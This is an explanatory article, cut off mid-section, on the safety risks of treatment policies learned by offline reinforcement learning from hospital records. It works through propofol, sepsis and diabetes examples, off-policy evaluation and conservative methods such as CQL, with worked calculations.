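# Safety risks of offline-trained treatment policies in anaesthesia, chemotherapy and mechanical ventilation

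## How a treatment policy is learned and scored from past records

A treatment policy is a rule that maps a patient's recorded condition to a recommended treatment, such as the next drug dose or ventilator setting. Researchers have derived such rules from hospital records for anaesthesia, mechanical ventilation, chemotherapy, sepsis and diabetes. Most use offline reinforcement learning, a family of methods that learn a policy for a sequence of decisions from a fixed set of past records, with no new trials during learning. The approach is cheap because the records already exist, but it produces a policy that has never been used to treat a patient.

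### The decision problem at the pump

During general anaesthesia, a pump can feed propofol, a sedative, into the patient's vein while the anaesthetist periodically reads the monitors and decides whether to raise the rate, lower it or leave it alone. Too much propofol can injure the patient, and too little can leave them awake during the operation. Each decision also affects the next, because the rate chosen now changes the blood pressure the anaesthetist will have to respond to later.

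Cai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Real-World Applications of Personalized Anesthesia Using Policy Constraint Q Learning*, framed this situation as a learning problem. The patient's *state* at each decision is the information available to the computer at that moment, here 19 numbers: age, sex, height, weight, body mass index and a standard grade of fitness for surgery; three arterial pressures, now and at the two previous moments; the use of sufentanil, a painkiller; and the target for mean arterial pressure, the distance from it and the latest change. The *action* is the treatment chosen, here an infusion rate $a$ between 0 and 1, where 1 is the largest dose in the dataset.

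The *reward* is a number that scores the result. Cai and colleagues give +1 when mean arterial pressure is within 15% of the target, +0.5 when it is 15% to 30% away, and −1 beyond that. They then subtract a penalty for drug use, which is the relative distance from the target multiplied by $a$, the pump rate as a fraction of its maximum. If the target is 80 mmHg, the pressure is 72 and the pump runs at 40% of its maximum, the reward is $1 - 0.10 \times 0.4 = 0.96$. At a pressure of 52 and the same pump rate, it is $-1 - 0.35 \times 0.4 = -1.14$. The reward does not include depth of anaesthesia, and its target is the patient's own average pressure over the whole operation, which is known only once the operation ends.

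One reward says little about a whole operation, so the quantity that matters is the *return*, the sum of rewards over the patient's course. Later rewards usually count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward 13 decisions ahead counts for about half as much as one now. The propofol study scores each step, but *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes a sepsis problem in which every reward is zero until the last decision, when the reward is positive if the patient survives and negative if the patient dies. This is closer to what doctors and patients care about, but credit for a single outcome must then be divided among as many as 20 decisions.

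A *policy*, written $\pi$, gives for each state either one treatment or a probability for each possible treatment. Its value is the average return of the patients it treats. The *action value*, or Q-value, written $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, is more useful for learning. It is the estimated return if a patient in state $s$ receives treatment $a$ now and $\pi$ makes every later choice. If the action values for every rate on the pump were accurate, choosing a dose would only require picking the rate with the largest one.

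All of this assumes that the state is a sufficient summary of the patient's history. Someone must choose that summary, and the choice can greatly affect the learned policy. Gottesman and colleagues sorted sepsis patients' measurements into 100 clusters and learned a policy using the cluster as the state. They repeated this four times on the same data, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies agreed with the original on about 26% of treatment choices.

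### Learning without trying treatments on patients

Reinforcement learning normally works by trial and error. A program learning to play a video game tries moves, often loses, and shifts towards the moves that scored well. In medicine, this would mean giving patients doses mainly to find out how bad those doses are. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, regard such exploration as unjustifiable outside a formal trial, and hardly anyone in the field disagrees.

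One way around the problem is to use a simulator. For propofol, pharmacokinetic and pharmacodynamic models use differential equations to describe how the drug spreads through the body and what effect a given concentration has. A program can repeatedly test any dose on a simulated patient, including overdoses and doses no doctor has ever given, without harming anyone. The results depend on how accurate the equations are, though, and Cai and colleagues point out that the parameters usually come from population averages, so the model may be badly wrong about an individual patient.

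Another option is behavioural cloning, which trains a model to predict what the clinician did in each state and then recommends that action. This method doesn't use the reward, so a perfect copy would reproduce clinicians' weaker decisions along with their better ones, and records contain plenty of both. Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, list some reasons for the weaker decisions, such as patients' preferences, shortage of time and resources, limited experience, and trials that contradict each other. They note that in some datasets the worse choices outnumber the better ones.

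Offline reinforcement learning starts from the same records but tries to improve on the *clinicians' policy*, the treatment pattern that produced them. (The technical literature calls it the behaviour policy.) Each row of data holds a state, the action the clinician took, the reward that followed and the next state. The classic way to extract a policy from such rows is Q-learning, which Nambiar and colleagues write as a repeated update:

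$$Q_{k+1}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\; \mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[\max_{a'} Q_k(s',a')\right]$$

The new estimate for giving treatment $a$ in state $s$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best treatment in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. The algorithm starts with arbitrary values and repeats this update, so that late outcomes come to affect the estimates for earlier decisions. If the propofol patient's reward at this step is 0.96 and the current estimate for the best dose at the next step is 10, then with $\gamma = 0.95$ the target for this step is $0.96 + 0.95 \times 10 = 10.46$. When there are too many possible states to list in a table, researchers train a neural network to reproduce these targets across all the rows, recompute the targets from the new network, and repeat. The finished policy picks the treatment with the largest Q-value.

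The maximum in that formula is a problem for offline learning because it is taken over every possible treatment, including those that the records rarely or never show in that kind of patient. If the estimated value of such a treatment is wrong, the records contain little or nothing to correct it. This is called *extrapolation error*, and most current methods try to limit it. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), for instance, lowers the estimated value of treatments that are uncommon in the records. The *coverage* of the records is the extent to which they contain examples of the treatments a policy would choose, in patients like those it would treat.

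For intensive care, many of these rows come from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its public database MIMIC-III covers 38,597 adults and 53,423 intensive-care stays between 2001 and 2012 (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*). It holds roughly hourly vital signs, infusions, laboratory results, notes and survival. Its successor, MIMIC-IV, holds 94,458 stays of 65,366 people from 2008 to 2022, with deaths up to a year after discharge (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). MIMIC-IV's curators deliberately left the data uncleaned, so implausible values remain. Because the two databases share a hospital and overlap by several years, training a policy on one and testing it on the other is a weaker test than it may sound.

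Real records are also irregular. A nurse may adjust an infusion twice in ten minutes, then not again for five hours. Most researchers therefore average the data into equal blocks of time (four hours in the sepsis example) before learning begins. Frost and colleagues found this step in 43 of the 50 offline studies they reviewed.

### Scoring a policy by finding patients who match it

The most direct way to evaluate a learned policy is to treat patients with it and average their returns, but few studies have done so. Of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, published between 2016 and 2026, three tested their policies prospectively in people and two in a simulated environment. The other 45 relied on *retrospective evaluation* alone, which estimates from old records how the new policy would have performed. *Insulin4RL* (2026), which introduces a dataset of insulin infusions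 in intensive care, describes this as the de facto standard for assessing both safety and efficacy. Retrospective evaluation is technically called off-policy evaluation, and its methods fall broadly into two families.

*Importance sampling* looks for past patients whose treatment happens to resemble what the new policy would have done, and gives them more weight. Write $\pi_b$ for the clinicians' policy and $\pi_e$ for the new one. Patient $n$, whose return was $R_n$, receives a weight that is a product of probability ratios, one for each decision, and the estimated value is the weighted average over all $N$ patients:

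$$w_n = \prod_{t=0}^{T_n} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat{V} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n$$

A decision doubles the weight if the new policy is twice as likely as clinicians to choose the treatment the patient received, and halves it if the policy is half as likely. With enough patients, the estimate converges on the right answer, provided that the clinicians' probabilities are correct, the records cover what the new policy would do, and the state includes whatever influenced both treatment and outcome. If the last condition isn't met, confounding by indication (sicker patients receive different treatment and also fare worse) biases the score.

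Having enough patients is the main difficulty. Many learned policies are fixed, meaning they recommend exactly one treatment in each state. If the clinician's treatment differs from the policy's even once, the patient's weight becomes zero and that patient drops out of the estimate. Suppose a policy matches the clinician at each of 20 decisions with probability 0.7, independently each time. The chance of matching throughout is $0.7^{20}$, or about 0.0008, so about 8 out of 10,000 patients remain. If clinicians chose each of the matching treatments with probability 0.7, each of those eight patients carries a weight of about 1,250. The estimated mortality is then 12.5% if one of them dies and 25% if two die. An estimate this unstable cannot support a safety claim, even though 10,000 patients is a respectable dataset.

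Gottesman and colleagues found the same collapse in real data. Of 3,855 test patients with sepsis, an average of 25 had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. Their stays were also shorter, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals against 13 in the whole cohort, because a short stay leaves fewer chances for the policy's choices to differ from the clinicians'. Even a policy that always picked the clinicians' most common choice, which is as close to ordinary practice as a fixed rule can get, left only 167 patients with a non-zero weight.

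Counting the patients who remain still flatters the estimate, because their weights may be very unequal. The *effective sample size* corrects for this. It is the number of equally weighted patients that would carry as much information as the weighted ones, and the usual formula, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, is

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_n w_n\right)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}$$

Eight patients with equal weights give an effective sample size of 8. If one patient has a weight of 1,000 and the other seven each have a weight of 1, it falls to about 1.01, and the estimate depends almost entirely on that one patient's outcome. Gottesman and colleagues use the same term for the number of patients with non-zero weight, so figures from different papers are not always comparable. In a study of stroke treatment, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), 44,894 patients had an effective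 sample size of 93.6, or 0.21%, compared with a common rule of thumb of at least 10%. The largest single weight was $9.8 \times 10^{14}$.

Weighted importance sampling reduces the problem by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$, which stops a few huge weights from pushing the estimate far outside a reasonable range. *Development and Validation of Heparin Dosing Policies Using an Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the plain version is unbiased but its variance grows with the number of decisions, while the weighted version has much lower variance. The weighted version does have some bias in finite samples. Gottesman and colleagues got plain estimates many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100, and they warn that a failure of that size should also lower confidence in the weighted estimates computed from the same patients. They also suggest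 that researchers evaluate policies that spread their probability over several acceptable treatments, since fewer patients then drop out of the estimate.

Another difficulty is that the denominator requires the probability that the clinician would choose each treatment, which no hospital records. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) notes that these probabilities are not known when human clinicians generated the data. Researchers can estimate them with a model, but an error in that model multiplies along the whole chain of decisions.

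### Scoring a policy by regression

*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) avoids the weights. It trains a model to predict the return of a fixed policy, and it needs no clinicians' probabilities. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced it in terms of costs. In terms of rewards, each round computes a target for every row $i$ of the records,

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q_{k-1}\big(s'_i, \pi(s'_i)\big)$$

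and then fits a new model $Q_k$ that predicts $y_i$ from the recorded state and treatment. The procedure resembles Q-learning closely. The one change is that the maximum over treatments has gone, and in its place stands the value of the treatment that the policy under evaluation would choose next. After enough rounds, the average of $Q(s_0, \pi(s_0))$ over patients' first states is the policy's score. Where the course of treatment has a fixed number of decisions, *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (2021) sets out a version that starts after the last decision, with a value of zero, and works backwards. If the policy is randomised, that version averages the next value over the policy's probabilities.

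Every patient contributes to the regression, so the estimate does not swing about as importance sampling does. It can be steadily wrong instead. Le and colleagues proved a bound on the error which shows where the danger sits. With high probability,

$$|V - \hat{V}| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma^{1/2}}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}\left(\sqrt{\beta}\,(2d + \varepsilon) + \frac{2\gamma^{K/2}\,\bar{C}}{(1-\gamma)^{1/2}}\right)$$

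Here $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the dataset grows, and the last term, in which $\bar{C}$ is the largest possible cost or reward at one step, shrinks as the number of rounds $K$ increases. The values of the other two quantities, $\beta$ and $d$, are assumptions. The coefficient $\beta$ measures coverage, meaning how much more often a policy might reach some combination of state and treatment than the records do, in the worst case. If clinicians give some treatment to only one in a thousand patients of a certain kind, $\beta$ can be a thousand or more, and its square root, over 30, multiplies the error. If they never give it, the simple condition that Le and colleagues offer for keeping $\beta$ finite fails. The quantity $d$ measures how badly the chosen type of model can misrepresent the updates, and Le and colleagues concede that it cannot be estimated in general. The fraction in front is also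 large, about 87 at $\gamma = 0.95$.

This is a worst-case bound, and FQE often does much better. Le and colleagues found that it clearly beat importance sampling and related estimators on a simulated racing car and roughly equalled the best of them on a small grid puzzle. Neither task involved missing measurements or a doctor who had noticed something about the patient and not written it down. *Doubly robust* estimators make most of the prediction with a regression and correct it with importance weights. This reduces the variance from the weights, but in the sepsis data Gottesman and colleagues found that the regression model's overly high predictions also inflated such an estimator's results.

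### Advice and closed-loop control

Both kinds of score estimate what would happen if the policy made every decision. How much control the policy has in practice depends on how a hospital connects it to the patient. In an advisory system, the policy recommends a treatment, and a clinician accepts, changes or ignores it. Gottesman and colleagues imagine this arrangement, with a physician choosing among several possible treatments, each shown with a level of confidence. In a closed-loop system, the policy's output goes directly to the pump or ventilator, the next measurements go back to the policy, and a person steps in only if something looks wrong.

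Cai and colleagues define their propofol policy as the controller of the pump, although they tested it only on records. Automation in anaesthesia dates from the 1980s, but older controllers follow an explicit formula, such as one that changes the infusion in proportion to the gap between the measured and desired depth of anaesthesia. An engineer can work out in advance how such a formula will respond, whereas a neural network policy has no comparable formula to inspect.

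In an advisory system, a clinician can stop an unsafe dose if they have time to think and reason to doubt it, whereas in a closed loop the dose reaches the patient before anyone reviews it. Advisory use also makes the policy harder to evaluate, because the patient receives some treatment the policy recommended and some the clinician chose instead, and a retrospective score for the policy alone does not measure that mixture. Review is a weaker safeguard when recommendations are frequent. A recommendation about fluids every four hours leaves time for discussion, but the propofol policy adjusted its dose more often than the anaesthetists did, and a person asked to approve each change would soon do so by habit.

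There are three views on whether policies learned this way can be used safely. The first is that a policy can be made safe by keeping it close to clinical practice, where the records show what happens to patients. The second is that records alone cannot justify using a policy on patients, however well it scores on past data. The third is that safeguards must be built and tested around the policy: dose limits, monitors, and a way for the system to refuse and hand the decision back to a clinician.

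## The case for policies that stay close to clinical practice

Two doctors may treat similar patients differently, and the same doctor may treat them differently on a quiet morning than at the end of an overloaded clinic. Supporters of staying close to clinical practice argue that a policy can pick out the better decisions in the records and combine them. They say the risk should be low because the policy recommends only treatments that doctors already give to similar patients.

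Nambiar and colleagues found room for improvement in the prescribing recorded in the Singapore Diabetes Registry. They studied 1,302,461 prescription visits by 71,863 people with type 2 diabetes. Doctors aim to bring these patients' HbA1c, a blood marker of average sugar levels over recent months, down to 7%, but they left the prescription unchanged in 51.2% of the visits where it was higher. Nambiar and colleagues suggest this may reflect inertia, though some of those decisions were probably right, for instance when a new drug had not yet had time to work.

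Offline reinforcement learning can do better than imitation because it can combine parts of different patients' treatment. Suppose one patient receives a good first dose and a poor second one, another receives a poor first dose and a good second one, and both pass through the same state in between. Q-learning can link the good first dose to the good second one because it values the first dose by the best treatment available in the next state, regardless of which patient received it. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a simulated four-legged robot that had to cross a maze by combining pieces of poor routes. Their method scored 61.2 on one medium-sized maze and 15.8 on a large one, while behavioural cloning scored 0 on both. However, the simulated maze follows the same physics every time, and patients are less consistent.

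### How an unseen dose becomes a recommendation

When an algorithm goes beyond recombining, the danger is extrapolation error. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named the problem and traced how it grows.

At the last decision in a course of treatment, a neural network might estimate the values of three possible doses at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. If every recorded patient who reached this state received the dose valued at 0.7, only that estimate is based on the outcomes of those patients. The network extrapolates the other two from other patients and other doses, and nothing in the records corrects them. Ordinary Q-learning still recommends the dose with the highest estimate, 0.9, though the true value of that dose might be 0.95 or 0.1.

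Taking the maximum adds to the problem because it tends to select the estimate that is too high by the most. Suppose ten unseen doses each have a true value of 0.5, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. The largest of the ten estimates will then average about 0.81. Dividing the dose range more finely adds more estimates, and so more chances of a large error.

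The update then carries the error back to earlier decisions. Suppose the earlier decision brings no immediate reward and $\gamma = 0.95$. A treatment that leads to the three-dose state gets a target of $0.95 \times 0.9 = 0.855$, when the records support only $0.95 \times 0.7 = 0.665$. Another treatment that leads to a state worth 0.75 gets a target of about 0.71, so it should rank first, but it ranks second. The policy chooses wrongly between two treatments that doctors commonly give because it overestimates the value of a later dose that none of them gave.

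Trying the overvalued dose would expose the error, but an offline program cannot try it. Fujimoto and colleagues trained two copies of one algorithm on identical data from a simulated hopping robot, but let only one copy control the robot. The other copy did much worse in every trial. When the data came from a trained expert, the offline program soon moved to actions that the expert had not taken, and its value estimates diverged, so learning from the records of excellent doctors would not prevent the problem. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reported a similar failure in Atari video games, where existing algorithms did worse than the policy that had produced their data.

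### Lowering the value of unseen treatments

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues introduced, adds a penalty to the training objective. In the version that Nambiar and colleagues also used, the penalty in state $s$ is

$$\alpha\left[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_b}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\right]$$

The first term, a log-sum-exp, is a smooth approximation of the largest value among all treatments. The second is the average value of the treatments that clinicians gave. The penalty is large when the network assigns some treatment a much higher value than those in the records, and the weight $\alpha$ sets how much the penalty matters relative to fitting the recorded outcomes.

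For the three doses, $e^{0.6} + e^{0.7} + e^{0.9}$ is about 6.30, and its logarithm is 1.84. Subtracting 0.70, the value of the only recorded dose, leaves a penalty of about 1.14 at $\alpha = 1$.

To shrink the penalty, each training step subtracts from each dose's value the step size times that value's effect on the penalty. In the log-sum-exp, the effect is the dose's *softmax weight*, $e^{Q(a)}$ divided by the total of 6.30. The weights are 0.29, 0.32 and 0.39. The recorded dose also appears in the second term, which contributes −1, so its net effect is $0.32 - 1 = -0.68$. With a step size of 0.1, training lowers the value of 0.9 by 0.039 and the value of 0.6 by 0.029, and raises the recorded dose's value by 0.068. The values become 0.57, 0.77 and 0.86. After a second step, the recorded dose has the highest value, 0.83, and the next highest is 0.82.

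The rest of the objective then pulls the recorded dose back towards 0.7, because that is what patients' outcomes support. The unseen doses have no outcomes to pull them up again, so the policy settles on the recorded dose. It may have missed a better one, which supporters of this approach accept as the price of safety. (The arithmetic treats the three values as separate numbers. In a neural network they share parameters and partly move together.)

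Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough $\alpha$, a policy's estimated value in the recorded states is very likely to be no higher than its true value. The guarantee covers only the policy's average over treatments, so the estimate for any single treatment can still be too high. The proof also assumes, for simplicity, that every treatment has some chance of appearing in every recorded state, but doctors never give some treatments to some patients, often for good reason.

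### Three other ways to stay near the records

Batch-constrained Q-learning, from Fujimoto and colleagues, leaves the values alone and restricts the maximum. The target for each row becomes

$$r + \gamma \max_{a' \,:\, (s',a') \in \mathcal{B}} Q(s',a')$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of recorded combinations of state and treatment. In the three-dose example, the maximum covers only the recorded dose, so the update carries 0.7 back to the earlier decision.

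Few patients share exactly the same state, so the practical version trains another network to generate treatments that resemble the recorded ones. The method draws $n$ candidates, allows each to shift by at most $\Phi$, and picks the one with the highest value. It amounts to behavioural cloning with one candidate and no shift, and to ordinary Q-learning with unlimited candidates and shifts. Fujimoto and colleagues tested it on data from an expert controller that acted at random 30% of the time, with noise added to its other actions. The learned policy did much better than the controller, which is what supporters hope for from records of mixed quality. Fujimoto and colleagues also proved that a version using a table of states matches or beats the policy behind the data from any recorded state, but the proof assumes that a treatment always has the same result in the same state, which isn't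 true of patients.

Scott Fujimoto and Shixiang Gu proposed a simpler method, TD3+BC, in 2021. It takes an existing algorithm for continuous actions, TD3, and adds a behavioural cloning term. For a recorded state $s$ and treatment $a$, the policy is trained to maximise

$$\lambda\, Q\big(s,\pi(s)\big) - \big(\pi(s) - a\big)^2$$

Suppose clinicians ran a pump at 0.4 of its maximum rate, and the estimated value rises by 0.05 for each 0.1 increase in that fraction. Without the squared term, the policy would run the pump at full speed. With the squared term and $\lambda = 0.2$, it would run the pump at 0.45 of the maximum.

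Implicit Q-learning, which Ilya Kostrikov, Ashvin Nair and Sergey Levine introduced in the same year, never uses the value of an unseen treatment during learning. For each state, it estimates a value near the top of what the recorded treatments achieve, using a regression that gives more weight to treatments above the estimate than to those below. If two equally common doses have values of 0.5 and 0.7, and the regression uses a weight of 0.9 above the estimate and 0.1 below, the estimate is 0.68. The estimate replaces the maximum in the update. The policy then imitates the recorded treatments, with more weight on those whose value exceeds the estimate.

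The propofol policy of Cai and colleagues and DeepVent, a policy for ventilator settings, both use methods from this family.

### How close is close enough

Each of these methods has settings that determine how closely the policy follows clinicians. If the penalty for departing from their practice is too weak, the policy again relies on extrapolation. If it is too strong, the policy copies what clinicians usually do, even where the records contain good evidence for a different treatment.

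A small calculation shows how soon this can happen with CQL. Suppose doctors give dose A to 95% of patients in some state and dose B to 5%, and the outcomes show that A is worth 0.7 and B is worth 0.9. If the two values can move freely, training stops where

$$Q(a) = y(a) - \alpha\left(\frac{p(a)}{\pi_b(a)} - 1\right)$$

Here $y(a)$ is the value that the outcomes support, $p(a)$ is the softmax weight and $\pi_b(a)$ is the share of patients who received the dose. When the two estimates are equal, both softmax weights are 0.5. The penalty lowers the estimate for B by $9\alpha$ and raises the estimate for A by about $0.47\alpha$, which closes the gap of 0.2 at $\alpha \approx 0.02$. With any larger $\alpha$ the policy recommends A, even if data from thousands of patients show that B is better. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how CQL's underestimate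 grows as the policy departs from the one behind the data, and disappears only when the two match exactly.

Kumar and colleagues point out that a smaller $\alpha$ is enough with more data. But their formula for a sufficient $\alpha$ contains constants that nobody knows for a hospital dataset, so researchers try several values and compare the results.

Nambiar and colleagues did this with the diabetes records. At each visit, their policy chose among 13 options: keep the prescription, raise its doses, lower them, or add one of ten types of drug. The reward was +1 for an HbA1c of 7% or less, −2 for severe low blood sugar, and −4 for complications or death. For comparison, they trained a double deep Q-network, a standard Q-learning method, without the penalty. The retrospective score in the table comes from weighted importance sampling.

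| Policy | Agreement with doctors | Treatment intensified when HbA1c was above 7% | Retrospective score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 100% | 40.3% | −6.7 |
| CQL, $\alpha = 1.0$ | 62.5% | 37.8% | 3.7 |
| CQL, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 64.3% | 39.9% | 3.6 |
| CQL, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 50.7% | 57.5% | 5.5 |
| CQL, all options resampled to equal numbers | 41.3% | 76.1% | 5.7 |
| Q-learning without a penalty | 1.5% | 97.5% | −3.1 |

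The policy without a penalty agreed with doctors at only 1.5% of visits, so unchecked extrapolation is a danger with medical records as well as with simulated robots. At the other extreme, CQL with $\alpha = 1.0$ intensified treatment slightly less often than the doctors did, so it reproduced the inertia that was supposed to leave room for improvement.

The other two columns are less reliable. The intensification rate counts every increase as appropriate, so a policy that almost always adds drugs scores very well on it. The retrospective scores vary widely between random splits of the data (the doctors' score has a standard deviation of 3.5 over three splits), so the difference between 5.5 and 5.7 means little.

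Nambiar and colleagues' main proposal was the resampled policy. The most common option accounted for 64.0% of visits and the rarest for 0.01%, so CQL had little chance of recommending the rare ones. To correct this, the researchers resampled the training records until every option appeared equally often, which multiplied the rarest option's share by 776. But the rarest option accounts for only about 130 visits in the registry. Repeating those visits hundreds of times weakens CQL's penalty without adding patients, so a few lucky outcomes can look like strong evidence. A milder version, which only reduced the number of records for common options, multiplied no option's share by more than about 5.5 and still scored 5.1. It seems the safer way to get most of any benefit from resampling.

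Nambiar and colleagues also enforced four prescribing rules. The policy could not add metformin or an SGLT2 inhibitor when kidney function was too low, a GLP-1 drug after pancreatitis, or a sulphonylurea for patients over 70. Whenever the policy's preferred treatment broke a rule, a filter replaced it with the highest-value permitted treatment. Such filters are central to the view that policies must have safeguards around them, but here they also support keeping policies close to clinical practice. Before filtering, CQL with $\alpha = 1.0$ obeyed each rule at least 98.7% of the time, compared with 88.1% to 94.3% for the policy without a penalty. Nambiar and colleagues proved that the maximum loss in expected return from filtering depends on how often the policy would have broken the rules, so a policy that rarely breaks them loses little. Resampling reduced this advantage. Compliance with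 the sulphonylurea rule fell to 93.1%, and the policy's score dropped from 5.7 to 4.7 after filtering.

The variation among doctors that makes this approach promising can also cause problems. If half of them run a pump at 0.2 of its maximum and the other half at 0.8, the squared term in TD3+BC pulls the policy towards 0.5, a rate that none of them uses. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Constraint Conflict in Offline RL*, propose giving more weight to recorded actions near the policy's own choice and aiming for a kind of median instead of the mean. Their method did best on five of nine simulated robot tasks, but they did not test it on patients. CQL has no such averaging term, and Kumar and colleagues found that it performed well on mixed data. On one walking task that combined expert and random behaviour, it scored 91.1, against 2.7 for the best alternative. However, *Reducing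 Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* found that CQL's performance on such tasks fell as the share of random behaviour rose.

### When ordinary treatments lead to unfamiliar states

A more basic objection is that CQL measures how unusual each treatment decision is separately. Suppose that, at each four-hour decision, 30% of doctors would give a patient with sepsis a large dose of fluid. No single large dose is unusual, so a policy might choose one six times in a row. If doctors' choices are independent from one decision to the next, only $0.3^6$ of patients, about 7 in 10,000, have had that treatment. The records then contain very few patients like this one, so even the estimate of what doctors would normally do is unreliable.

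CQL's penalties add up over the course of treatment, but the rarity of a treatment sequence multiplies with each unusual choice. By the formula above, choosing the large dose every time adds a penalty of at most $2.3\alpha$ per decision, or $14\alpha$ over six decisions, yet it makes the whole sequence about 1,400 times as common under the policy as under the doctors. Kumar and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that a policy may meet unfamiliar states in use, even though training never uses value estimates for such states. Batch-constrained Q-learning partly prevents this by training two value networks and giving more weight to the lower estimate, which discourages treatments that lead to states where the networks disagree.

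Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, answer the objection by constraining the whole course of treatment. Their method, which Yan and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, starts by building a model that predicts a patient's next state from the records. A classifier that they call the guardian then labels every combination of state and treatment as familiar or unfamiliar. Finally, an algorithm trains a policy inside the model, subject to the limit

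$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h\, \hat{g}(s_h,a_h)\right] \le \bar{c}$$

where $\hat{g}$ is 1 for an unfamiliar combination and 0 for a familiar one. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the left side is roughly the expected number of unfamiliar steps. A limit of 0.05 then keeps the chance of meeting any at all to about 5%. The sixth dose of fluid would count against the limit because of the state the patient was in, however common the dose itself might be. Separate limits cover the patient's condition. In the sepsis study, these concerned blood oxygen saturation below 92% and urine output below 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour.

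Yan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, such a policy stays in the familiar region for a chosen number of steps and performs nearly as well in reality as in the model. The proof relies on the strong assumptions that the data have at least a minimum density everywhere in that region and that the guardian's settings are already suitable. The step from the model to real patients also rests partly on an argument that they call heuristic, and their experiments used a simpler guardian than the one the proof covers.

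The amount of data is an even bigger difficulty. The bound on the error contains the term

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N\,h^{2n+m}}}$$

in which $N$ is the number of recorded steps, $\delta$ is a permitted chance of failure, $h$ is the width over which the method smooths the data, and $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of state and treatment variables. The sepsis study had 13 and 2, so the exponent is 28. With $h = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$, reducing this term to 0.1 would take about 80 billion recorded steps. The study's 18,923 intensive-care stays, with at most 20 steps each, supply fewer than 400,000. The theorem may describe how the method behaves with limitless data, but it says almost nothing about a dataset of this size.

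The May 2025 preprint also contains a slip. Its theorem puts the chance of a faulty guardian at no more than $\exp(-2N^2 g)$, where $g$ is a small margin that the user chooses, but the proof derives $\exp(-2N g^2)$. With $g = 0.01$, limiting that chance to 5% takes 13 records by the first formula and about 15,000 by the second. MIMIC-III can supply 15,000 records, so the bound is still usable with the second formula. However, the proof assumes that the records are independent, and successive measurements of the same patient are not.

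On MIMIC-III, the policy chose doses of fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and its reward was higher when a standard organ failure score was lower. Its estimated mortality was 1.38%, compared with 6.32% for clinicians, and its average return was 51% higher than theirs. Without the guardian, the same algorithm almost never agreed with clinicians, and its average return was 7.7, compared with 73.5 for clinicians.

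Adding the guardian to CQL had a different effect. It raised agreement with clinicians from 79% to 91%, but also raised estimated mortality from 4.86% to 5.53%, closer to the clinicians' own figure. This suggests that staying in familiar states doesn't lower mortality by itself. The policy with the lowest estimated mortality agreed with clinicians on only 55% of decisions, which is hardly close to practice in the everyday sense. Even without the guardian, CQL's estimated mortality was below the clinicians', which doesn't fit the claim by Yan and colleagues that CQL can imitate clinicians but not improve on them.

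The mortality estimates for all the learned policies come from simulated patients. The simulator predicts a patient's next state from similar cases in MIMIC-III, and the policy with the lowest estimated mortality was trained in a similar simulator built from the same database. If that simulator wrongly makes a treatment look beneficial, the policy learns to favour it, and the evaluation then counts the same error as a benefit. The 78% reduction is good evidence that the policy learned to do well in its simulator, but much weaker evidence that it would save patients.

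## Anaesthetic dosing: a propofol policy learned from surgical records

Propofol acts and wears off quickly, so it is well suited to continuous adjustment by an anaesthetist or a machine. It doesn't relieve pain, so patients usually receive an opioid such as remifentanil or sufentanil as well. Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, describe the dangers of a wrong dose. Higher doses depress breathing and blood pressure, and early evidence links very deep anaesthesia to complications after surgery. Too low a dose can leave the patient aware during the operation, which is rare (an estimated 0.13% of cases) but can be severely traumatic. In elderly, injured or critically ill patients, a dose that reliably prevents awareness may also destabilise the circulation.

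A change in the infusion rate can take more than two minutes to have an effect, so a controller that keeps raising the rate until it detects a response will overshoot. The only remedy for an overdose is to stop the pump and wait for the body to clear the propofol. The dose a patient needs can also rise suddenly when the surgeon makes an incision.

### Controllers trained on simulated patients

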